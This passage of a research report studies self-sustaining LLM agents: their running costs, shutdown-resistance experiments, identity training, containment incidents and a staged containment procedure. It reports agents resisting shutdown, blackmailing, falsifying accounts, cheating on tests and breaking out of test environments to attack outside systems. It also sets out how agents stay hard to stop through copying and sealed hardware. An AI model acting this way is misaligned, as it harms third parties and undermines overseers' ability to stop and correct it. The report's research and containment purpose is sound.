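Under Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, an agent's expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost. The table applies their five kinds of cost to the daily budget of an imaginary agent that does eight hours of useful work a day. The model price of roughly $1 an hour is what Qu and colleagues quote for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, under certain configurations. The other figures are illustrative.

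| Cost | Assumption | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 8 hours at $1 | $8.00 |
| Outside tools | A few paid searches and services | $1.00 |
| Server | $15 a month | $0.50 |
| Transaction fees | 5 payments at 5 cents | $0.25 |
| Failures and retries | A quarter of model and tool costs | $2.25 |
| Total | | $12.00 |

This agent would need three commissions like Bronsdon's every two days, or 120 blog posts a day at ten cents each. The developer's $200 week is about $29 a day, which would cover the budget more than twice if it continued.

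Freelance work pays better, but only if the agent can do it. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as game development and architecture. A project counts as a success when the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues took this as a sign that agents were still far from supporting themselves.

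That figure is more than a year old, and a higher success rate would make a large difference to the budget. Let $s$ be the share of projects that succeed, $F$ the fee for a successful one and $c$ the cost of each attempt. The agent breaks even if

$$sF \geq c, \quad \text{or} \quad F \geq \frac{c}{s}.$$

Suppose each attempt takes one day and costs $12. If the agent succeeds in 2.5% of projects, the fee has to be at least $480 for it to break even. At a success rate of 40%, the fee would only have to be $30.

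An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money if it is rarely paid. Suppose an agent has enough savings to run for 30 days and attempts one project a day. If its success rate is 2.5%, it has a 47% chance of earning nothing before the savings run out, however high the fee is. With a 40% success rate, that chance would be below one in a million.

These figures overstate the agent's prospects in some ways. A model that succeeded in 40% of projects might cost much more than $1 an hour. The agent also receives its projects from the benchmark, whereas a real freelancer has to find clients, pass identity checks and get paid. Qu and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together, and a success rate alone measures neither. They also point out that an agent could support itself in one narrow field where it makes a profit, without being good at every kind of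 work.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels by how much they depend on a particular person or company. Each level includes the abilities of the ones below it.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use tools, with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | End the process or revoke its credentials |
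| 2. Self-funded | Hold and spend its own money and cover its costs | Shut down the host or account it depends on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Persistent through copies | Start copies elsewhere and transfer its keys and memory to them | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own code and tactics when conditions change, and test the changes | No single party can reliably do so |

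Automaton can copy itself and edit its code, which are features of the top two levels. But the evidence suggests that most automatons belong at level 1, because nobody has shown that they cover their costs. They also rely on Conway Cloud for servers and models, so a copy on another Conway server gives little protection if the service closes.

Copying itself doesn't help an agent that is losing money. An agent with $72 and no income lasts six days if it spends $12 a day. If it gives half the money to an offspring that spends at the same rate, each lasts three days, and together they can make six attempts at a project, the same number the first agent could have made alone.

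At level 3, an agent's survival becomes a race. Qu and colleagues write the condition for persistence as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

which means that new copies must start working faster than people remove old ones. Even then, a small family of copies can die out by bad luck. If every copy independently faces the same constant rates, a standard result in population theory gives a family of $n$ copies a probability of

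$$\left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)^n$$

of eventually disappearing. Suppose that each copy produces another every 10 days on average, and that people remove a copy after 20 days on average. A single copy then has a 50% chance of leaving no surviving line, but for ten copies the chance is only about 0.1%. Early removal is therefore much more effective. The independence assumption matters, however, because a provider that closes all the copies' accounts on the same day can wipe out a large family.

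A developer may keep some control by sharing one wallet with all the copies, because withdrawing the funds can stop them from growing. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that share income with the developer to appear first, since they are profitable. Automaton instead gives each offspring its own wallet, which Qu and colleagues associate with the most autonomy.

They also consider the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents. They reply that central control can make these agents rarer but can't rule them out, because an agent may spread across several providers and countries. This reply depends on the agent reaching level 3, which no agent in their paper has clearly done.

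### Spore.fun: agents that issue tokens and breed

Spore.fun, which predates Automaton by more than a year, tried to avoid depending on a single host. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing on sealed hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) follows the project through its agents' posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its developers.

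Each agent begins by issuing a token, its own cryptocurrency that people can trade. It promotes the token on X and pays for its computing from the money it holds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. The program copies the agent's settings, randomly changes some of them (such as how often it posts), and starts an offspring with its own token. If the agent doesn't reach the target within a set period, for example 14 days, it destroys itself and its remaining money goes to a common fund.

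The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six agents, four agents and one agent. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead and only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. At a running cost of $100 a day, that would last more than three years without further income. An agent that receives one windfall can therefore keep running long after people have lost interest in it.

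The token's price reflected speculation more than anything the agent did. Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted large sums almost as soon as they appeared. Automated traders known as snipers then began buying up new tokens at launch, leaving nothing for ordinary buyers. The developers twice changed the launch procedure to protect the offspring, so the agents were not quite as self-reliant as they were meant to be under the project's rules.

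Adam and Eve ran on identical code but reacted differently when a developer proposed letting the community contribute to their offspring's settings. Eve welcomed the idea, while Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and the model's randomness, not to any intention, though Adam's post looks like a wish for independence. The memories were easy to manipulate. People on X got an agent to repeat an insult by repeating it many times themselves.

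Hu and Rong also reject the idea that the agents feared death. The agents tried to survive because their program required them to issue tokens, pay for computing and reproduce. The study describes five unexpected developments, none of which was an attempt by an agent to escape destruction. However, the 17,214 posts that Hu and Rong collected came from the original agent, which survived, so they are poor evidence of how the other agents behaved as their deadlines approached.

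### Resistance to shutdown without a motive

The sealed hardware matters more here than anything the agents wrote. This hardware, called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that hides the program inside it even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A Spore.fun agent keeps its wallet keys there, so its host can't read them or alter its decisions. Because the agent rents computing from a market of many hosts, it can survive the loss of one machine.

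*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses this case to distinguish an agent's autonomy, or how far it acts without human direction, from its sovereignty, which the paper defines narrowly as how hard it is for outsiders to stop it. A highly autonomous agent on an ordinary cloud server may still stop as soon as the provider closes the account, while a program that follows a few rigid rules can be almost impossible to stop if it runs on the right infrastructure.

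A blockchain program can be hard to stop solely because of the network that runs it, even if it contains no AI. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) gives the example of The DAO, a program on Ethereum that went wrong in 2016. The DAO had no language model and no wish to continue, but halting it required a disputed change to the entire network.

The hardware would protect a Spore.fun agent just as well if somebody replaced its language model with a script that posted the same message every morning. Even a model strongly disposed to preserve itself can do little to keep running on a laptop if the owner shuts the lid. Qu and colleagues assume that their self-sovereign agents follow instructions and pursue goals set by a developer, but these agents could still become hard to stop.

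Shutdown tests such as *ShutdownMod* can't detect this kind of resistance, because they measure how a model responds to a request. A model that always agrees to stop could run inside an agent that never receives the request, or that has no mechanism for acting on it. Agents can also go rogue without trying to sustain themselves. The newsletter Hyperdimensional discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, which it calls rogue but not sovereign, did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing.

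In a speculative paper, Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, and that anyone can revive it by adding money, even decades later. If its owner dies while it still has money, the agent keeps running, because nothing on the blockchain registers the death. Spore.fun's self-destruct rule is an exception that its developers chose to include.

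But hard infrastructure protects an agent only to the extent that the agent doesn't depend on anything else. Truth Terminal, an earlier agent that received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, depended on an X account, which X could suspend. Spore.fun's agents have the same weakness. X limits how often they can post, requires a verified phone number for developer access and can ban accounts that it considers manipulative. A ban would cut an agent off from the people who buy its token, though an agent with $114,072 could keep running for a long time.

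It is also unclear whether Spore.fun's developers gave up control. Hu and Rong's 2025 case study mentions a "kill switch" that lets the developers end any agent at will, but their 2026 paper states that even the original developers can't terminate an agent after launch. The design may have changed between the two, or the later paper may present a goal as something the project had achieved. Neither paper reports an attempt to override an agent's program and stop it, so the claim that nobody can is based only on the design.

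## What the experiments share and where they differ

A Spore.fun agent with a wallet in sealed hardware and one of Szeider's agents reflecting on the Ship of Theseus are both language models running in a loop, but their set-ups allow very different behaviours. In this comparison of the main experiments, "not possible" means that the set-up gave the agent no opportunity for the behaviour.

| Experiment | Survival condition | Identity statement | Stakes | Runs | Self-continuation | Resource seeking | Shutdown resistance |
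|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider's task-free agents | None | "Autonomous, task-free agent" | None | 18 | Not seen | Not seen, though agents could only ask | Not possible |
| Masumori and Ikegami's grid | Energy | A name only | Simulated | Six per model in the main tests | Seen | Seen | Not possible |
| Emergence World | Energy | Named character with a role | Simulated | Five towns of ten agents | Seen in some towns | Seen | Not tested |
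| Chopra's bitcoin agents | Token budget | "Agent 41,000" | Simulated | 2 | Seen | Seen | Not possible |
| FinBot-7 | Dismissal, announced only | Named finance agent | Simulated | 20 | Seen | Not possible | Seen, cause unclear |
| Palisade's maths problems | None in the main version | None | Simulated | 13 models | Seen | Not possible | Seen |
| *ShutdownMod* | None | Coding agent | Recorded sessions | 63,000 responses | Seen, rarely | Not tested | Seen, rarely |
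| *SurvAIval* | Deletion or limits, if the agent agrees | A job | Simulated | 6,944 episodes | Seen | Agents kept access | Seen |
| OpenLife | Budget, later an allowance | "Artificial life" | Real | One run, six agents | Seen | Seen | Not tested |
| Automaton | Balance | Name and constitution | Real | No trials | Built in | Reported | Not tested |
| Spore.fun | Deadline to reach a market value | Named agent with its own token | Real | 14 agents | Built in | Seen | Not tested |

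No experiment here gives an agent a real budget to sustain itself and then orders it to stop. The agents in the large stop tests had nothing to earn. Researchers therefore have to combine results from very different set-ups to work out whether telling an agent to sustain itself makes it harder to stop.

The behaviour in the table has four main explanations. The agent may be following its prompt, or playing a part that it learned from text about living things and AI. It may have worked out that it must keep running to finish its task. Or training may have given it a lasting disposition to keep itself going. Several could be true of the same agent, but they lead to different predictions.

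### Following the prompt

If an agent is only following its prompt, it should try to keep going when asked to and stop when clearly asked to stop. Much of the evidence fits this. Sami looked for income after its creator told it to earn a living, and the models in DeepMind's rerun always allowed the shutdown once the prompt made that the priority.

Masumori and colleagues also found that their agents solved assigned problems competently but were markedly worse at finding and solving the problems that would have helped them persist. One would expect an agent with a strong drive to survive to do better. This is only modest evidence against such a drive, though, because choosing one's own problems is harder than solving assigned ones, whatever the motive.

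Instructions can't explain all of the self-preservation in these experiments, because Grok 4 often resisted shutdown even when the user had told it to allow one, and some agents in *SurvAIval* preserved themselves although nobody had told them to. However, a prompt can suggest survival without ordering it, as the Sugarscape prompt did.

### Playing a part

An agent that is playing a part should respond to cues about what kind of story it is in. GPT-4o attacked much less often when it was told, in one sentence, that it was a player in a game. Every SurvivalBench question includes a similar cue, because Lu and colleagues' prompt begins "This is a scenario simulation". The benchmark's rates may therefore describe how models behave when told they are in a simulation, and could be higher or lower without that sentence.

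*SurvAIval* offers some evidence against role-play as an explanation. It varied eight pressures, including how dramatically the scenario described the consequences for the agent. If agents were role-playing, a more dramatic description should affect their behavior. But only changing the consequence from deletion to restriction reduced the self-preservation in which agents cited their own fate. This doesn't rule out role-play, because an agent could be playing a character that cares about deletion but not about tone.

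If models are playing a role they learned from text about AI, changing that text in their training data should change how they behave. Researchers have tested this directly.

### Training text about misbehaving AI

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The training data was about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. The researchers left this data unfiltered for one model. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which together made up about 9% of the web text. For the other two, they kept the unfiltered data and added invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, equal to about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's added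 documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between two actions. One action is bad but would help with many goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers had based the invented documents on 2,671 of the questions and kept the other 1,503 out of the training material. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

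| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the documents did not cover. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices by six points on related questions and did not raise it on others. A model that guesses between two actions will choose the bad one half the time, so a rate of 51% isn't clear evidence of a learned tendency to misbehave. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm.

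Companies train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After the same further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

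These models are small and answered questions without using tools. The questions covered many kinds of misbehaviour, so the results don't show how much of a model's self-preservation comes from text about AI. The additional training was simpler than what leading companies do.

Other experiments changed models after their initial training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises one by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave more widely. Standard safety training made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between such cheating and being bad. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of character cheats, as well as how to cheat.

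A model's descriptions of itself can have a similar effect. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on that model's self-descriptions, it also became misaligned, at a slightly higher rate. Training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect. The content of the descriptions may matter little, because models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

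*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) describes the result closest to self-preservation, which comes from Chua and colleagues. They trained models to claim consciousness, and the models' stated preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring also changed. The role a model learns can therefore include views about its own survival, even when the training text does not mention survival.

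### Running as a means to the task

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the behaviour in these experiments to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, and rejects the idea of a survival instinct. This is essentially Omohundro's argument. It predicts that agents will resist while their work is unfinished and stop when the work is done or somebody else can do it.

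The maths problems and the clinic scenario in *SurvAIval* both fit this pattern. In the maths experiments, DeepMind's agents stopped readily once they had finished, but their prompt also told them to prioritise shutdown.

But Anthropic's agents resorted to blackmail even when their replacement had the same priorities. *SurvAIval* also found that the threat of deletion affected self-preservation that agents explained by citing their own fate, while four of the other pressures affected only self-preservation that they explained by citing the task. An agent's stated reasons can be wrong, but if concern for the task explained everything, it would be odd for different pressures to affect the two kinds. Chin's account seems right for the maths problems but incomplete for the rest.

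This explanation is also hard to distinguish from following the prompt. An agent told to solve ten problems may avoid a shutdown because its goal is to get the problems solved, or because it is following the instruction literally. Experimenters could test this by telling the agent that another system will solve the rest. An agent whose only goal is the result should then stop, while one that follows the instruction literally might continue.

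### A lasting disposition

A lasting disposition should show up under many different prompts and differ between models that receive the same prompt. In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, Angelo (2026) reported that Emergence World's Grok agents died out within four days, while the Claude agents all survived. Rates of self-preservation in *SurvAIval* also varied widely between models. The prompt can't explain these differences because it was the same for every model.

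However, the models may have learned something more like habits for particular situations than an instinct to survive, since their behaviour depended so much on circumstances. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in *SurvAIval* but nearly always obeyed a verified order to stop. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in most of Masumori and Ikegami's trials without food, but in a long run on a grid with plenty of food, it often shared energy and attacked only occasionally.

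Some evidence suggests that training can strengthen such preferences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. But those models date from 2022 or earlier, and questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how an agent would act.

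*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a neater test. A model gets the same figures on two software systems twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its possible replacement. If the model recommends keeping the current system in one role and replacing it in the other, its recommendation depends on whether it is the system that would be replaced. The score is the share of cases in which this happens.

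The test rules out real differences between the systems as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out role-play. Its prompt casts the model as a candidate arguing for its own installation, and a person asked to argue both sides of a debate would also switch positions. A better test would add a third role, an outside adviser who gains nothing either way, and ask for an honest recommendation in all three roles.

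Playing a part and having a disposition may not be separate explanations for self-preservation. If a model learned from its training text how a threatened AI behaves, and acts that way whenever it reads a threat, then it has a disposition to play that part. Changing only the prompt can show what triggers the behaviour, but researchers would have to change the training, as Tice and colleagues did, to learn where it comes from.

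### Which self is at stake

The "self" in "self-preservation" could be the model's weights, the current session, the memory files or the whole family of models. In most of these experiments, the weights were never at risk. When a Sugarscape agent died, the program deleted an entry from a grid, and the company's servers kept running the same model for other users. When an OpenLife agent spent its budget, its files stayed on disk. *SurvAIval* threatened some agents with the deletion of their weights, but only as part of a fictional scenario.

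OpenLife's agents in effect treat memory as the self. According to their records, at each waking a self without memory reads its predecessor's diary and reconstructs "me" from it. Each agent's peers also sign a code computed from its memories. Sami and uro run on the same weights but count as separate agents. If the researchers moved sami's files to another model, the signatures would presumably still identify the agent as sami.

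Hao and Ho tested whether what a model identifies with changes what it protects. They took five open models and trained versions of each to identify with its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. For each identity, they used 1,200 short exchanges that explained what "I" refers to and when it ends. They removed anything that stated a wish, a value or a plan, so the models learned what they were but not that they should protect it.

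The models then had to approve or reject changes that would end one of these things without affecting how well the work got done. Hao and Ho also proposed shutting the model down and handing its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated system. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What the model identifies with | Rejected ending it, before training | Rejected ending it, after training | Accepted an identical copy | Accepted an unrelated system |
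|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 84% | 13% |
| No identity training | – | – | 47% | 58% |

The averages in the rejection columns come from Hao and Ho's results for each model. In their main text, they instead report that resistance rose for all five identities, by 8 to 52 percentage points. Those figures conflict with the results for each model, which show no increase for goals or preferences. One of the untrained models declined to answer most of these questions, so its percentages are based on few answers.

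The results for copies are clearer. When the same weights would run elsewhere, a model that identified with its weights usually accepted its own shutdown, while one that identified with its running process almost never did. How strongly an agent resists an order to stop can therefore depend heavily on what it identifies with.

Some identities also seemed to make models more likely to approve copies of themselves. After training to identify with something that could exist in several places, models approved a copy that served no purpose in 42% to 53% of cases on average, up from 15%. Gemma's approval rate instead fell from 69% before training to at most 12% afterwards, while the other four models had almost never approved such copies before training. Hao and Ho find the increase worrying because nothing in the training text mentioned wanting copies.

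Hao and Ho also let models configure a successor. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose to train the successor to see itself as their continuation in 43% to 48% of cases, compared with 4% for models without that training. Hao and Ho describe this as acting against the operator's instruction, but the published scenario leaves the choice to the model. In all of these experiments, models without tools stated their choices in writing, and nobody knows whether an agent would act on such choices.

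An LLM agent, as this report uses the term, is closest to a sixth identity that was tested, which combines the weights with the tools, access and memory the model acts through. In four of the five models, versions trained on this identity resisted losing their weights less than versions that identified with the weights alone. An agent that counts its accounts and files as part of itself may try to protect those too.

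Developers' published rules mostly leave open what an AI's self is. OpenAI's forbid the assistant to pursue self-preservation for its own sake but don't define the self, and Anthropic's treat Claude's nature as unresolved. Writing "you are artificial life" in a prompt doesn't settle the question either. According to Hao and Ho, Douglas and colleagues argue that changing what a model takes as itself can affect its behaviour as much as changing its goals. Douglas and colleagues changed it through system prompts, which any operator can write.

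### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the experiments varies the pressures independently while also giving the agent a real order to stop. *SurvAIval* comes close, starting with 12 scenarios in which all eight pressures favoured self-preservation and lowering one pressure at a time. This shows what each pressure adds when the others are high, but not whether two of them matter only in combination. Testing every combination would take $2^8 = 256$ versions of each scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues varied many features independently, but they measured misbehaviour in office scenarios with no real order to stop.

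Three factors would be enough to begin with for self-sustaining agents: an identity statement, a survival condition and an assigned task. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The identity statement could be "You are artificial life" or, in the control, "You are a software agent". The survival condition would give a balance and state that the program stops at zero, while the control would give an equally mundane figure, such as free disk space. Neither version should tell the agent to survive, because that would be a task. The assigned task should be long enough that the agent is still working on it when it receives the order.

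Partway through the run, while plenty of money is left, the operator sends a signed stop order that the agent can verify. The program must end if the agent does nothing to prevent it, and the agent must have some way to prevent it, such as a restart timer it can edit. A switch the agent cannot reach ends the run a few minutes later. The outcome is whether the agent did anything to keep the program running, judged by the tool log rather than the agent's own account.

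The effect of a factor is then the difference between two averages. For the identity statement, with $\bar{y}$ as the share of runs with resistance,

$$\Delta_{\text{identity}} = \bar{y}_{\text{with}} - \bar{y}_{\text{without}},$$

where each average covers four of the eight combinations. Every run counts towards all three effects, which keeps the experiment fairly small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%, an experimenter needs about 585 runs on each side, or roughly 150 per combination and 1,200 per model. Detecting an interaction of the same size, for example if a survival condition matters more to "artificial life" than to a software agent, takes about four times as many.

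| Explanation | Where resistance should appear |
|---|---|
| Following the prompt | With an unfinished task, unless the prompt puts stop orders first |
| Playing a part | With the identity statement, especially alongside the survival condition |
| Running as a means to the task | With an unfinished task, unless another system will complete it |
| Lasting disposition | At similar rates in all eight combinations, but at different rates in different models |

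The experimenter should write several versions of each sentence and assign them at random, because rewording alone changed the results so much in Kozachek and Srivastava's study. To follow up on the exceptions in the table, the experimenter should add two sets of runs, one with a rule that stop orders take priority and one with another system ready to take over the work. To test whether agents protect their files more than their current session, the experimenter could add to the stop order, in half of the runs, that the memory will be deleted too.

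The experiment would still not fully separate a learned role from a disposition. That would require comparing models that differ only in the text about AI in their training data. Tice and colleagues have released such models, but they are too small to work as capable agents.

### Why behaviour that depends on a prompt can still be dangerous

Some operators, including those who started automatons, want prompts that lead agents to protect themselves, so the problem would remain even if agents did so only when prompted. For example, if there were a million agents, one in a thousand had a survival prompt, and one in twenty of those resisted a stop order, somebody would have to stop 50 agents by other means.

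An operator also doesn't control everything an agent reads. OpenLife's agents rewrite their own identity files, and liv ran a command because of a stranger's email. Even an ordinary request, such as Palisade's list of maths problems to solve, can lead to self-preserving behaviour that an operator wouldn't expect.

An agent's motive matters little once it can act, as FinBot-7's falsified accounts showed. Whether an agent copies its files to another server because it fears death or because the story seems to call for it, its operator has the same problem. The copy may run on a different company's model, so closing one account wouldn't stop it.

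Behaviour that now comes from a prompt could also be trained into later models. Agents on a budget publish posts about their struggle to stay alive, and companies train new models on text from the web. The experiments on training text suggest that enough such posts could affect how those models behave. The risk from these posts seems small for now. The smallest set of invented documents that Tice and colleagues used contained about 500 million tokens, far more than a few agents' blogs, and the documents about badly behaved AI had little effect.

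## How to contain such experiments

Containment works the same way whatever an agent's motive, but most limits make the agent's situation less like the one the experimenter wants to study.

### What three experiments gave up

| Experiment | What the agent could reach | What limited it | Loss of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider's task-free agents | Its own memory and the operator | No tools for acting on anything else, ten cycles | No means of acting on a wish to continue |
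| Chopra's bitcoin agents | A computer, web, mailbox and wallet simulated by a second model | No internet for either model, 50 turns | No real customers, and both agents suspected a simulation |
| OpenLife | The open internet, with real accounts | Metered money, monitoring, people able to halt any agent | Little, though people supplied the accounts and the allowance |

Szeider's agents could do so little that they could hardly have harmed anyone, but this also means their behaviour gives little evidence of what an agent would do to keep running. Chopra's agents could do far more, and because their world was simulated, nothing they did affected a real person. But a simulated world can contain clues that a real one wouldn't. Inverted Passion mentions an early run that Chopra discarded because the simulator had put details of the bitcoin wallet into every response.

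OpenLife kept the most realism and accepted the most risk. Masumori and colleagues kept session logs, budget logs, chat messages and a history of code changes. These records show what an agent has done, but they don't block its actions. The agent liv ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email, and the paper mentions no check that could have stopped the command. The researchers were more cautious about other people running such agents, and have withheld the full code partly because of the risk of misuse.

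### Why wording is not containment

OpenClaw describes the safety reminders in its default prompt as advisory and directs operators to four kinds of enforced limits. A tool policy determines which tools the agent can call. Approvals hold a command until a person agrees to it. Sandboxing runs the agent's commands in an isolated environment, and allowlists restrict the chat channels.

An operator can tell whether a limit is enforced or only stated in the prompt by imagining the model replaced with one that ignores its prompt. A limit of five emails a day would still hold if the mail server rejects the sixth, but not if the limit exists only in the prompt.

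Enforced limits also need protection from the agent. OpenClaw's tool for changing its own configuration won't rewrite the command approval settings. An agent with unrestricted command-line access on the same machine might be able to edit those settings another way, so the most important limits should be on a different machine or account.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) explains why agents of this kind are "insecure by default". The agents read untrusted material, act without waiting for a person, load extensions and have access to files and credentials. Each of these is manageable alone, but together they let a hidden instruction on a web page cause a real action. The paper proposes a design framework but doesn't test it. Its argument applies especially to an agent that must earn its own income, because the agent has to read messages from strangers to find customers.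 If it saves a stranger's instruction in its memory, that instruction may influence it for weeks.

### Test agents that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies found that their own containment had failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of their ability to attack software, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

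The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI describes such tasks as lacking "a safe exit". Many agents already had the right answer but believed that the grader would require more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's grader didn't make the check they expected.

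An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, about seven weeks before a security alert on 19 July led to the discovery of the intrusion. The people who handled an outage in early July did not know what the earlier signs meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

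OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in six of 141,006 test runs. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out of the test environment.

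The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and continued. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it was not. The newest stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked. In one run, the agent needed a phone number to open an account and tried to get money to pay for one, but failed. It sought this resource to complete its task, although nobody had told it to earn anything.

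As far as anyone can tell, these agents were not trying to survive. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, observes that OpenAI's agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain computing power elsewhere, as would have been rational if they had wanted to avoid shutdown. The weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, where somebody could have cut the power. Anthropic likewise found no case of a model copying itself to outside machines or deliberately trying to escape.

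The incidents matter for survival experiments because an agent told to "earn money or stop" may also have no safe way to quit. None of OpenLife's agents could cover its costs by honest work. An agent that can't succeed within the rules and loses everything if it gives up is in much the same position as the agents stuck on the 198 unsolved tasks.

### When the internet access is deliberate

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to a live survival experiment, because AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer project's maintainer to approve harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

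Staff learned what was happening from a general security alert rather than a monitor watching the test, and they ended all the runs within an hour of it. AISI had judged live access acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access. OpenLife's twelve weeks without serious harm, on models from early 2026, are therefore weak evidence that the same arrangement would be safe with a stronger model.

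AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. Prompts do have some effect. When OpenAI repeated its test with the software and system prompt that ChatGPT uses, a model's rate of attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so the prompt may account for only part of the drop. If one run in a hundred went wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 10,000.

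### What OpenAI changed, and the switch that failed

In August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation and made it compulsory to monitor its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also expanded the part of its training that rewards models for asking for clarification or stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

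On 20 September, another research model reached the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An agent that acts every five seconds would take 1,800 actions in that time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models.

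Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. By October the company had built offline environments for training and testing, and had its strongest models attack them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In 35 seconds, the agent in the example could take seven actions.

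Few hobbyists could build anything comparable, but they can use models that are easier to contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all testing models with some safeguards removed. An operator who rents an ordinary released model keeps the provider's safeguards, and Anthropic believes these would have blocked what its models did.

### A procedure in four stages

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The rules it now asks outside testers to follow also suit survival experiments. The stages below combine these rules with lessons from the earlier experiments.

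| Stage | What the agent can reach | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Tools whose results a program or second model makes up | The stop control works every time, and the operator has read the traces |
| 2. Sealed computer | A real computer without internet, and a mailbox answered by colleagues | The agent has not tried to get around a limit |
| 3. Supervised access | Listed websites and people who have agreed to take part, with a person approving every message and payment | The person rarely has to refuse anything |
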